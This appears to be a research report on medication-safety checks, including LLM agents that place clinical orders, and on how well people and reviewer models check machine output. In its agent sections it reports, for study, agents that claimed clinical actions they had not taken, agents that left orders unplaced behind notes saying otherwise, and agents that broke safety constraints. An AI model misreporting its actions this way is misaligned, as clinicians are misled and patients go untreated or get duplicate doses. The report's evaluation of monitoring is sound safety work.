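In simulations, some double checks left out much of what they were meant to cover. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not notice it. In the other 15, their check did not cover that step. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

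### When a double check is worth its time

A thousand double checks at 6.4 minutes each take about 107 hours. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many dangerous errors reach the second nurse and what share of them she stops, as these invented examples show.

| | Dangerous errors per 1,000 doses | Stopped by the second nurse | Hours per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tablets, independent check | 1 | 50% | 214 |
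| Infusion calculated by hand, independent check | 50 | 50% | 4 |
| The same infusion, primed check | 50 | 5% | 43 |

Few hospitals would spend 214 hours to stop one error if they could use the time better, but four hours is little time to spend stopping a dangerous one. Double checks therefore make most sense for high-risk medicines and for steps that a scan cannot verify, such as calculating a child's dose, drawing up part of a vial or setting a pump by hand. A second nurse adds much less by rechecking what the scanner has just confirmed.

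*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, provides only weak evidence that double checks reduce errors. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not report clearly more errors than units that checked everything, though they should have done worst if double checks explained the difference. Units with many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or units that target their checks may be better at reporting errors.

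*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons that nurses skip double checks. A hospital that requires fewer double checks is more likely to get them done properly. It can also design them to be independent, for instance by having the second nurse enter her own calculated volume before the screen shows the first nurse's.

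### Infusion pumps linked to the order

Pump settings need a separate check because a nurse can scan the right bag and still set the wrong rate. In the simulated resuscitations, nurses made 17 slips in calculating infusion rates or programming the pump for intermittent infusions. Fourteen of these had major consequences, and they accounted for 23% of all clinically severe errors.

In Rotterdam, the share of doses given too fast rose from 3.4% to 5.1% after scanning began, perhaps partly because the observers saw more injections in the second period. The increase is not good evidence that scanning made nurses hurry, but scanning evidently did not stop them from giving some doses too fast.

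The limits built into a smart pump catch only the larger mistakes. Suppose the right rate is 5 ml an hour and the upper limit is 20. The pump flags the entry if the nurse types 50, but it accepts 15, three times the right rate, because that would be normal for some other patient.

When the pump is linked to the order, the nurse scans the patient, the bag and the pump, and the system sends the ordered rate to the pump. The nurse compares it with the order and presses start. She doesn't type the rate, so she can't mistype it. The link also ties the pump to a particular patient's order, which a library of limits does not do.

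Some errors remain. If the pharmacy has put the wrong concentration in the bag, the pump will deliver the wrong dose at the ordered rate. If the nurse connects the tubing from another bag, the screen may be correct while the patient receives something else. And if the doctor ordered the wrong rate, the link sends that wrong rate to the pump. Typing the rate by hand could introduce a mistake, but it also gave the nurse a reason to consider whether the rate was sensible.

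The nurse's check is therefore most useful for following the tubing from the bag through the pump to the patient and asking whether the rate is right for this patient now. An urgent infusion started before anyone has entered an order can't use the link, so it is a good candidate for an independent double check.

### Withholding a dose

An order that was right when the doctor wrote it can be wrong by the time the medicine is due. Suppose the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia also takes a tablet for high blood pressure. When it is due at eight in the morning, she is pale and dizzy, and her blood pressure has fallen sharply. The scan gives no warning because the tablet, wristband and time all match the order. The nurse should hold the tablet and call the doctor.

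Doctors can plan for some of these changes by adding a condition to the order, such as not giving a heart drug if the pulse is below 60. Koppel and colleagues found that software could make such conditions easy to miss. Nurses had to click an icon to see them, and the icon looked the same whether or not it led to any information. Software that requires a pulse reading before it accepts the scan would be safer.

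Nurses can also withhold a dose wrongly. After the London ward introduced electronic charts, a nurse saw a warning that a patient had two orders for the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and left out the dose. The doctor had used two orders because the dose alternated from day to day. In another case, a nurse saw a warning that an antibiotic had run past its intended duration, withheld it and planned to tell the doctors later.

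Holding a dose is safest when the nurse tells the prescriber straight away, so that someone decides whether to cancel, change or give it. If the nurse waits to mention it, the patient can miss a needed antibiotic, even when the pause was sensible.

### When the patient says the tablet looks different

Patients who have taken a medicine for years often know its colour, shape and usual time. If a patient says a tablet looks different, the pharmacy may have changed manufacturer, or the order may be wrong. A tablet dispensed to a wrong order will still match that order when scanned, so the patient may be the only person in the room with a reason to suspect an error.

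The nurse can deal with this in a few minutes. She holds back the tablet, reads its name and strength aloud, and asks what the patient takes at home and what it is for. If the answers don't fit the order, she calls the pharmacist or the doctor before giving the tablet.

Many patients can't do this check. They may be unconscious, confused, very young or taking the drug for the first time. What a patient has been led to expect can also weaken the check, as it did for the boy at UCSF.

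The slow-release venlafaxine on the London ward shows how a nurse could help by asking a question. Jheeta and Franklin counted it as an error because the doctor had ordered the ordinary form, but the tablets were the patient's own, and the researchers thought the order was probably the mistake. A scanner would have reported a mismatch, and a nurse who trusted the order would have replaced what were probably the right tablets with the wrong ones. The nurse would have done better to ask which form the patient took at home, and then to call the doctor.

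## Language-model agents that carry an order through several steps

An LLM agent can take an order from one step to the next itself, whereas an allergy warning, an order-review model and a bedside scanner each do one job, after which a person decides what happens next.

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to start treatment for a 72-year-old woman with pneumonia. The agent reads her allergies, creatinine and earlier test results, and drafts an antibiotic order. If the order-entry software warns about her kidney function, the agent lowers the dose or enters a reason for overriding the warning. It then messages the pharmacy that the first dose is urgent and orders a blood test for the next morning. The doctor might sign the draft or only get a summary afterwards.

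When several people handle the steps of an order, each of them may look at the record again. If one agent handles them all and misreads a patient's creatinine at the start, the same misreading affects the dose, the override reason, the message to the pharmacist and the monitoring plan. These all agree with one another, so the order looks well supported.

### Where designers put the clinician

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that calculates the patient's risk scores, checks allergies and interactions, looks at earlier cultures, and queues an antibiotic for a physician to review and sign before release. In the paper's own tests, however, the agent writes each order without a physician's signature, and software grades it.

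*MedicalOS* (Zhu and Wu, 2025) automates more of the steps. The system interviews the patient, searches old records, requests tests, writes reports, makes referrals and recommends medicines at discharge. It rates its own confidence from 1 to 10 and normally stops requesting tests once the rating passes 7. Clinicians are supposed to verify its reports, using a viewer with keyword search and a list of sources. But Zhu and Wu describe no mechanism for holding back a recommendation until a clinician accepts it.

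Zhu and Wu tested MedicalOS on 214 simulated patients and report a diagnostic accuracy of 90%. This figure is the average similarity in meaning between the system's diagnosis and the correct one, so a wrong but related diagnosis could still score well. The system was supposed to recommend three medicines for each patient and did so for 202 of them. Zhu and Wu counted the medicines but did not grade whether the recommendations were right.

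Researchers at Oracle Health AI, part of a company that sells record systems, tested a much more limited agent in *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The agent can only search a patient's chart, answer a question and cite the records it used. Whoever asked the question still makes the treatment decisions. Utah's renewal system, with its plan to phase out most physician review, is closer to full automation.

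Most research on medical agents has not gone as far as prescribing. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published up to June 2025. About 59% of the systems did not plan treatment or prescribe, and about 92% could not start work on their own in response to an event such as a new laboratory result. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies up to July 2026 and found that the evidence still came mostly from benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert evaluations.

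### Tests in simulated records

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by two physicians, using the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients. Half the tasks only require reading the record. The others can also require writing to it, such as ordering a test or a medicine. In the first results, from January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, completing 85% of the reading tasks and 54% of the others. Most models did better on the reading tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 53% of them and 71% of the others.

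Agents now complete nearly all these tasks. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a second version of the benchmark gave agents a better prompt, calculation tools and a memory of past failures. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1 reached 91% on that version. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a specialised health model had scored 94.0% and the best frontier model in the comparison 93.7%. Before extra training, the specialised model often chose the right action but wrote an order that the record system rejected because a field was missing or a code was wrong.

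These scores mostly show that agents can follow precise instructions. The potassium task, for example, supplies the threshold, the dose formula and the drug's code. The original benchmark also never places the orders. It returns a success message to the agent for any readable request and grades the request afterwards.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is much harder. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice, and a typical task takes 27 searches, orders and other actions. The agent can order medicines and tests, book appointments and send messages, and the software checks what the agent placed in the record. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of all tasks and 41% of prescribing tasks on a single attempt, but it completed only 28% of tasks in all three attempts. Stronger models have come out since that test in May 2026, so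 the best current score is probably higher.

The low scores partly reflect the length of the tasks. Each task has about seven graded stages, and the agent must pass all of them. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each stage would complete about 48% of the tasks (0.9⁷). The grading also covers documentation, so an agent can fail a task without producing a dangerous order.

The two best models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety caution. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right order in their notes but never placed it. A doctor who read only the note would think the patient was being treated. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found a similar fault in agents that talk to patients, some of which claimed to have taken clinical actions when they had not.

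Models that diagnose accurately can still act unsafely. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), frontier models with high diagnostic accuracy broke safety constraints in more than half of high-risk cases.

Unreliable connections cause another kind of error. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on tasks they could normally do, but with faults such as lost replies and out-of-date results. The agents failed 32–68% of these runs. In one test, the record saved the agent's entry, but the confirmation never arrived. With a simple retry rule, one model created 51 duplicates in 60 trials. If the entry were a medicine order, the patient could get two doses.

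Small models can also be inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each task five times. With a setting that allows more variation, one model's orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 28 of these, the difference involved a dose, a recorded value or a code. These results are weak evidence of how often current frontier models' orders would differ between runs, but GPT-5.5's drop from 46% to 28% suggests that larger models are inconsistent too.

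The records are the most realistic part of simulated tasks, and in both MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench they come from real patients. The tasks differ most from real work in what happens around the record, since no pharmacist calls with a question and no nurse reports that the patient looks worse. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists out-of-date chart information and poor handovers among the failures that such tests tend to miss. Benchmarks also treat the record as accurate, although a hospital record can be hours behind the patient's condition.

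### A potassium order based on yesterday's result

The woman with pneumonia had a low potassium level yesterday morning, 3.1 mmol/L. Her doctor ordered replacement potassium, and a nurse gave it last night. Her kidneys have since worsened, so her body is retaining potassium. At six this morning the nurse took more blood, and the true level is now 5.6, which is too high. More potassium could disturb her heart rhythm and, at worst, stop her heart.

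At half past seven, an agent checks whether the patient needs potassium and finds the 3.1 reading. MedAgentBench's instructions call for 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium for every 0.1 that the level is below 3.5. The agent correctly calculates 40 mEq and orders it for nine o'clock.

Who could notice that the agent lacks the new result depends on where that result is. The laboratory may already have posted it, and the agent missed it because its search returned only part of the list. Or the laboratory may still be working on the sample.

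| Checkpoint | New result is in the record | New result is still in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit in the order-entry software | No, 40 mEq is an ordinary dose | No |
| Rule comparing the order with potassium results | Yes, if the hospital has one and it uses the latest result | Only if it rejects old results |
| Pharmacist | Yes, by opening the results | Perhaps, from the date of the 3.1 or a rising creatinine |
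| Dispensing scan | No, the packet matches the order | No |
| Bedside scan | No, everything matches | No |
| Nurse | Yes, by opening the results | Perhaps, because she took the blood and knows a result is due |

The rule in the second row would be the most dependable check if it worked, but US hospitals' software has done badly on warnings that need laboratory results. Even when a warning appears, the agent may be the one to answer it. If the software prompts for a reason to give potassium, the agent can truthfully enter yesterday's potassium result of 3.1.

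The pharmacist can catch the error in either case, but only by looking beyond the order. Potassium chloride was among the ten drugs whose orders Mayo Clinic pharmacists verified in a median of ten seconds. If the agent's message reads "potassium 3.1, replacing per protocol", the pharmacist may correctly confirm that 40 mEq is the right dose for a potassium level of 3.1 and check nothing else.

Last night's dose is another clue, but the agent may misinterpret it. As Cuturrufo and colleagues point out, an order in the record does not show that anyone gave the medicine. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna about events such as vaccinations during completed visits, and in half the runs told it how the record marks a visit as completed. This raised the share of fully correct answers, including exact citations, from 41% to 51%. But when the record did not contain enough evidence to answer, the model recognised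 this 29% of the time, down from 49%.

A nurse who has looked after the woman since last night doesn't have to infer what happened, because she remembers giving the potassium and taking the blood. She can hold the nine o'clock dose and call the laboratory. A nurse who has just come on shift may not know about the potassium or the blood sample unless a colleague mentioned them.

### Adding a second model as reviewer

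Suppose the hospital has a second model check the agent's orders. If this reviewer gets only the agent's summary, which lists a potassium of 3.1 and a dose of 40 mEq, it confirms the arithmetic and approves the order. Giving it the results that the agent retrieved doesn't help unless it also checks how old they are.

A reviewer that searches the record itself would find the 5.6 if the laboratory had posted it. If not, it would find the same 3.1 as the agent and approve the order, even though it meets the usual definition of an independent check. Using a model from another company would not help, because both models would still depend on the same out-of-date record.

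*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how much it matters what the reviewer can see. The study took correct agent runs from MedAgentBench, including extra potassium and magnesium tasks, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six open models judged the correct and faulty runs separately. Each score is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged, so a reviewer that flags everything scores zero.

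Reviewers who saw only the final answer scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of correct runs. When they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record's responses, they scored 0.75 across all errors. Seeing the record's responses made a large difference, but seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score and lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. This resembles a double check in which the second nurse already knows what the first nurse concluded.

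Ghafouri also tried a fixed set of rules that checked, for example, whether the agent had looked up a laboratory result before ordering. The table shows how many errors of each type the rules and a majority vote of the six models caught.

| Planted error | Fixed rules | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
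| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Action reported but never taken | 100% | 90% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

The rules and the models together caught 97% of the errors, because they tended to miss different ones. Adding more models helped less. A majority vote of the six models should have caught about 95% of the errors, given their separate detection rates, if the models missed errors independently. It caught 87%, so more than twice as many errors got through as expected. Ghafouri also attributes the small gain from combining models to their overlapping mistakes.

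The rules scored perfectly partly because the design required every correct run to pass them before Ghafouri planted an error. The models are also small by current standards. Stronger ones may do better, particularly on misreported values, where some reviewers identified a value that contradicted the record but still labelled the run safe. But a stronger model given the same record would be no more likely to detect that a sample was still in the laboratory.

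False alarms would be a problem too. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best reviewer's warnings would be right. A hospital that had a person check each warning would risk the same fatigue that leads doctors to override alerts.

Zhan and colleagues' safeguard, MedGuard, rereads the record before accepting a result and checks whether an uncertain entry was saved before trying again. It raised success under faults by 14 to 47 percentage points on tasks that the models could otherwise do. But when a saved entry was temporarily missing from the record, rereading could not detect it, and all four models tested failed all 60 trials.

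For the potassium order, a simple rule would be a better safeguard than another model. The rule could block any replacement based on a result more than a few hours old, or it could check the laboratory's own system for a pending sample. Either version would hold the nine o'clock dose, because the first uses the age of the result and the second uses a source outside the record.

### What end-to-end automation gains and loses

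The most obvious advantage of an agent is speed. It can read a long record in seconds and order a follow-up test immediately, while a busy doctor may leave the order until the end of a round. It can also pass a dose from one system to another without retyping. The UCSF overdose began when a resident re-entered a dose at the pharmacist's request. But electronic ordering has already removed most transcription, so this helps less than it would have with paper orders.

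A better argument for agents is that they can keep checking without tiring. If the laboratory posts the potassium result of 5.6 at 8:20, a pharmacist who approved the potassium order at 7:40 has no particular reason to reopen it. An agent could compare every new result with every active order and stop the dose before 9:00. Few hospitals could pay people to do that. The agent would have to be triggered by new results, a feature missing from about 92% of the systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed.

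However, automation can remove people who catch errors while doing other work. The Boston nurses caught most of their ordering errors this way. A hospital that automates a handover to save time may not realise that the handover was also a check, especially if nobody recorded the errors caught there.

An agent could therefore make fewer mistakes than doctors and still leave patients worse off. Suppose doctors make errors in 5% of 10,000 orders and later checks stop 80% of them, so 100 errors reach patients. An agent makes errors in 2% of orders, but fewer people handle each order, and the remaining checks stop 40% of the errors. Of the agent's 200 errors, 120 reach patients. The checks would have to stop at least 50% to match the doctors' result. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench can help estimate an agent's error rate but not the share of errors that later checks would stop, because their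 simulated hospitals have no pharmacists or nurses.

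## How well people check a machine's work

A doctor's signature on an order drafted by an LLM agent protects the patient only if the doctor notices when the draft is wrong. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested a similar kind of approval by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

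The study shows that most of the errors in a machine's draft can get past a qualified person asked to edit it. Nobody in the study wrote replies without AI, so it can't establish whether the drafts made the messages worse.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by signing for an excessive dose that an agent proposed. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a missing blood test that the agent should have ordered.

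### When prescribing software is wrong

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both forms in 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training. Each student worked through nine invented cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a short history and three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient.

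The software gave no alerts in three cases, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in another three, and missed it and flagged a safe one instead in the last three. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check the alerts against the system's built-in drug reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
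| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students caught about half of the errors without the software, but only 22% when the software had missed them. Lyell and colleagues randomly assigned the cases to the three conditions, so the errors that the software missed were no harder to catch than the others. A person and the software can therefore miss the same error even when it isn't especially hard to see, because people check less carefully when they think the software has already checked.

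The experiment can't separate the effect of a missing alert from that of a false one, because the two always occurred together. A student who had just dealt with a false alert may have thought it had identified the problem in the case and stopped looking. The students were also inexperienced, and no patient was at risk.

Students made these errors even with the drug reference at hand. In some cases the researchers interrupted them with another task, which appeared only when a student opened the drug information. When the alerts were wrong, 116 of the 120 students opened it, but 79% of those 116 still missed the dangerous medicine. Many had probably looked up only the medicine that the software flagged.

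Alerts can still reduce the total number of missed errors. If software flags a share *f* of the errors, these students would miss 8.3% of the flagged errors and 77.8% of the rest. Overall, they would miss fewer errors than without alerts (49.1%) if *f* is above about 41%. US hospitals' software flagged about two-thirds of the dangerous test orders in 2018. At that rate, the students would miss about 32% of errors, but more than four in five of those misses would be errors the software had not flagged.

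### Pharmacists checking tablets

The final check of a filled bottle is a simpler task, because the pharmacist can see whether the tablets are right. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without, and 24 of each 100 contained the wrong tablets.

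The AI showed half of the pharmacists only whether each visible feature of the tablets matched. The others also saw a chart of the model's probabilities for its identifications. The model is normally right about 98.5% of the time, but the researchers picked images that lowered its accuracy to 79% so there would be enough mistakes to study.

The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. The figures without AI are averages across all the wrong bottles or all the right bottles.

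| Tablets | AI's advice | Without AI | AI, no probabilities | AI with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject (22 bottles) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (2 bottles) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept (60 bottles) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (16 bottles) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty protects pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong drug, but the evidence is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles for which the AI gave this advice, so each group made 30 decisions. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% correct is therefore two decisions, 25 against 23.

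The drawback of showing the probabilities is clearer. Pharmacists who saw them rejected about 6% of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, while those who didn't see them rejected under 1%. An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so this would mean roughly 60 extra second looks a week. That extra work is reasonable if it keeps even one dangerous drug from a patient. The pharmacists who saw the probabilities were also faster in every situation than those who didn't.

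Pharmacists also sometimes ignored good advice. Without the probabilities, they accepted 8% of the wrong bottles that the AI had told them to reject.

In a later study by the same group, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) found that 93% of the AI's wrong identifications confused two drugs of the same colour and shape. People are likely to confuse the same tablets, which is one reason a pharmacist may be a weak backup for this AI.

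Kim and colleagues had 50 pharmacists try two versions of the AI. One showed its advice from the start, and the other gave advice only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. After each bottle, the pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. An objection changed their trust by about ten points more than advice shown from the start, and trust fell furthest when the AI objected to a correct bottle. The paper doesn't report accuracy, but false objections may have the same effect as needless alerts.

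### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which could make wrong advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

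Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three unaltered cases, the drop in the other three averaged about 28 points. The drop may have been larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

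People can still wrongly rely on an AI answer when it cites its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but abandoning 23 right ones.

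In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who finds an answer plausible may also be more inclined to judge that a source supports it. But the physicians did read the sources, and they still often gave up the right answer.

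One large experiment seems more reassuring. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Wrong AI advice clearly reduced the public's accuracy, especially when a language model explained it, but hardly changed the physicians'.

However, the two groups did different tasks. The physicians had to name the condition from a photograph alone, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice can't lower accuracy much when it is already that low. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people because the students and physicians did the same task.

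### Rare errors and reliable machines

All of these experiments contained far more errors than a good system would make. A quarter of the bottles in the pharmacists' test held the wrong tablets, while Lester and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.5% for US community pharmacies. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The evidence comes mostly from visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

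Habit is part of the explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how someone who has answered "nothing there" 99 times gives that answer faster and may give it before finishing the search. A pharmacist who has accepted 99 good orders in a row could similarly accept the next one before finishing the check.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, possibly because its task was fairly easy. None of these studies had people review medication orders, so how much rarity affects misses there is unknown.

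If the percentages did carry over, a more accurate AI would still be safer overall. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of 10,000 orders and the reviewer misses 16% of those errors, so 160 get through. With a better AI that makes errors in 1% of orders, a reviewer who misses 30% of them lets 30 through. However, the reviewer catches only 70 errors instead of 840 while reading the same number of orders.

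A long run of correct output also gives people a reason to focus on other tasks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes automation bias to how people divide limited attention. A nurse or pharmacist with several urgent tasks will sensibly spend less time on the one that has never gone wrong. Lyell and colleagues note that very accurate automation makes the bias more common, so people become less able to catch failures as failures become rarer.

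*Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which the first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment had no group that saw mistakes from the start, so it doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

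### When a person improves on the machine

A person who reviews a machine's answers can correct wrong ones, but can also change right ones. Let *a* be the share of the machine's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

accuracy together = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A person checking a machine's answers improves on its accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, where *a* is the share of answers the machine gets right, *c* is the share of wrong answers the person corrects, and *w* is the share of right answers the person spoils. If the machine is right 90% of the time, *c* has to be more than 9 times *w*. If it is right 99% of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *w*.

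The results of two of the experiments are detailed enough to work out these rates. The tablet figures are for the AI that showed no probabilities.

| | Pharmacists checking tablets | Physicians answering skin questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 91% | 71% |
| AI alone | 82% | 87.5% |
| AI's wrong answers corrected | 81% | 34% |
| AI's right answers spoiled | 3% | 10% |
| Person and AI together | 94% | 83% |

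The pharmacists and the AI did better together than either did alone. The physicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than if they had accepted all its answers. The tablet AI was artificially inaccurate, which left more for the pharmacists to correct. But the pharmacists were also much better than the physicians at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, probably because they could compare two pictures in a few seconds, while a physician who doesn't know the answer to a hard question has no such quick way to check the AI's.

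In two trials of diagnosis, clinicians using AI did no better than the AI alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 US clinicians on written cases. The clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians using it. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone.

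According to *AI Consilium* (2026), meta-analyses from 2026 find that, on average, clinicians with a language model do better than clinicians without one in several kinds of diagnostic test. The size of the benefit varies widely, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

Specialists can be useful reviewers in their own field. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. The true rate is probably higher, because they could report only the fabrications they noticed. Cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall and usually identified its fabrications.

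Average accuracy is also an incomplete test of a safety check. When a pharmacist wrongly questions a good order, the doctor can explain it and the patient usually loses only some time, whereas stopping a tenfold overdose may spare the patient serious harm. A pharmacist who would lower average accuracy in a diagnosis experiment might therefore still be worth having, as long as an objection leads to a conversation rather than directly to a different treatment.

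### Time and skill

Reviewing a machine's work is not always quicker than doing the work yourself. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A hospital that adds AI drafts and then expects staff to handle more cases per hour may be asking them to skip the review.

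More time doesn't guarantee a better check. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts to help people find rare targets, and forcing them to respond more slowly did not work. The only attempt that worked mixed in short periods when targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms.

Time pressure may worsen the mistakes people make when they check a machine's work. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were hurried. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include some in which the AI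 was right.

The evidence on loss of skill is less direct. Each pharmacist or physician took part in the experiments only briefly, while a skill would probably fade over months or years. Studies of learning suggest how trainees might be affected. Lester and colleagues describe one that compared three ways of giving AI advice. All three made decisions more accurate, but people learned only when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation and left the decision to them.

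A junior pharmacist who approves AI reviews from the first day might therefore never learn to do them alone. That would matter because less skilled people are worse at rejecting bad advice. Xu and colleagues found that participants who got a case right only when the AI did were less accurate before they saw any advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and most of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

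### What makes a review likely to catch errors

It matters most that the reviewer can easily compare the machine's answer with the original information. This is the clearest difference between the pharmacists who improved on the AI and the physicians who didn't. It also helps explain why people can correct speech-recognition notes well, since a reviewer who remembers or can replay the dictation knows what the note should contain. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, although omissions were harder to spot.

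Giving people a source to check does little good if they don't use it, as the students with the drug reference showed. People defer to a machine more as its answer becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. A pharmacist checking a potassium order would therefore find a dated laboratory result more useful than a paragraph of reasoning.

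People defer less to a machine when they make their own judgement before seeing its answer, but their final decisions aren't reliably more accurate. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which physicians diagnosed better when the AI's advice came second, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse in that order because they rarely changed their minds. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, though clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

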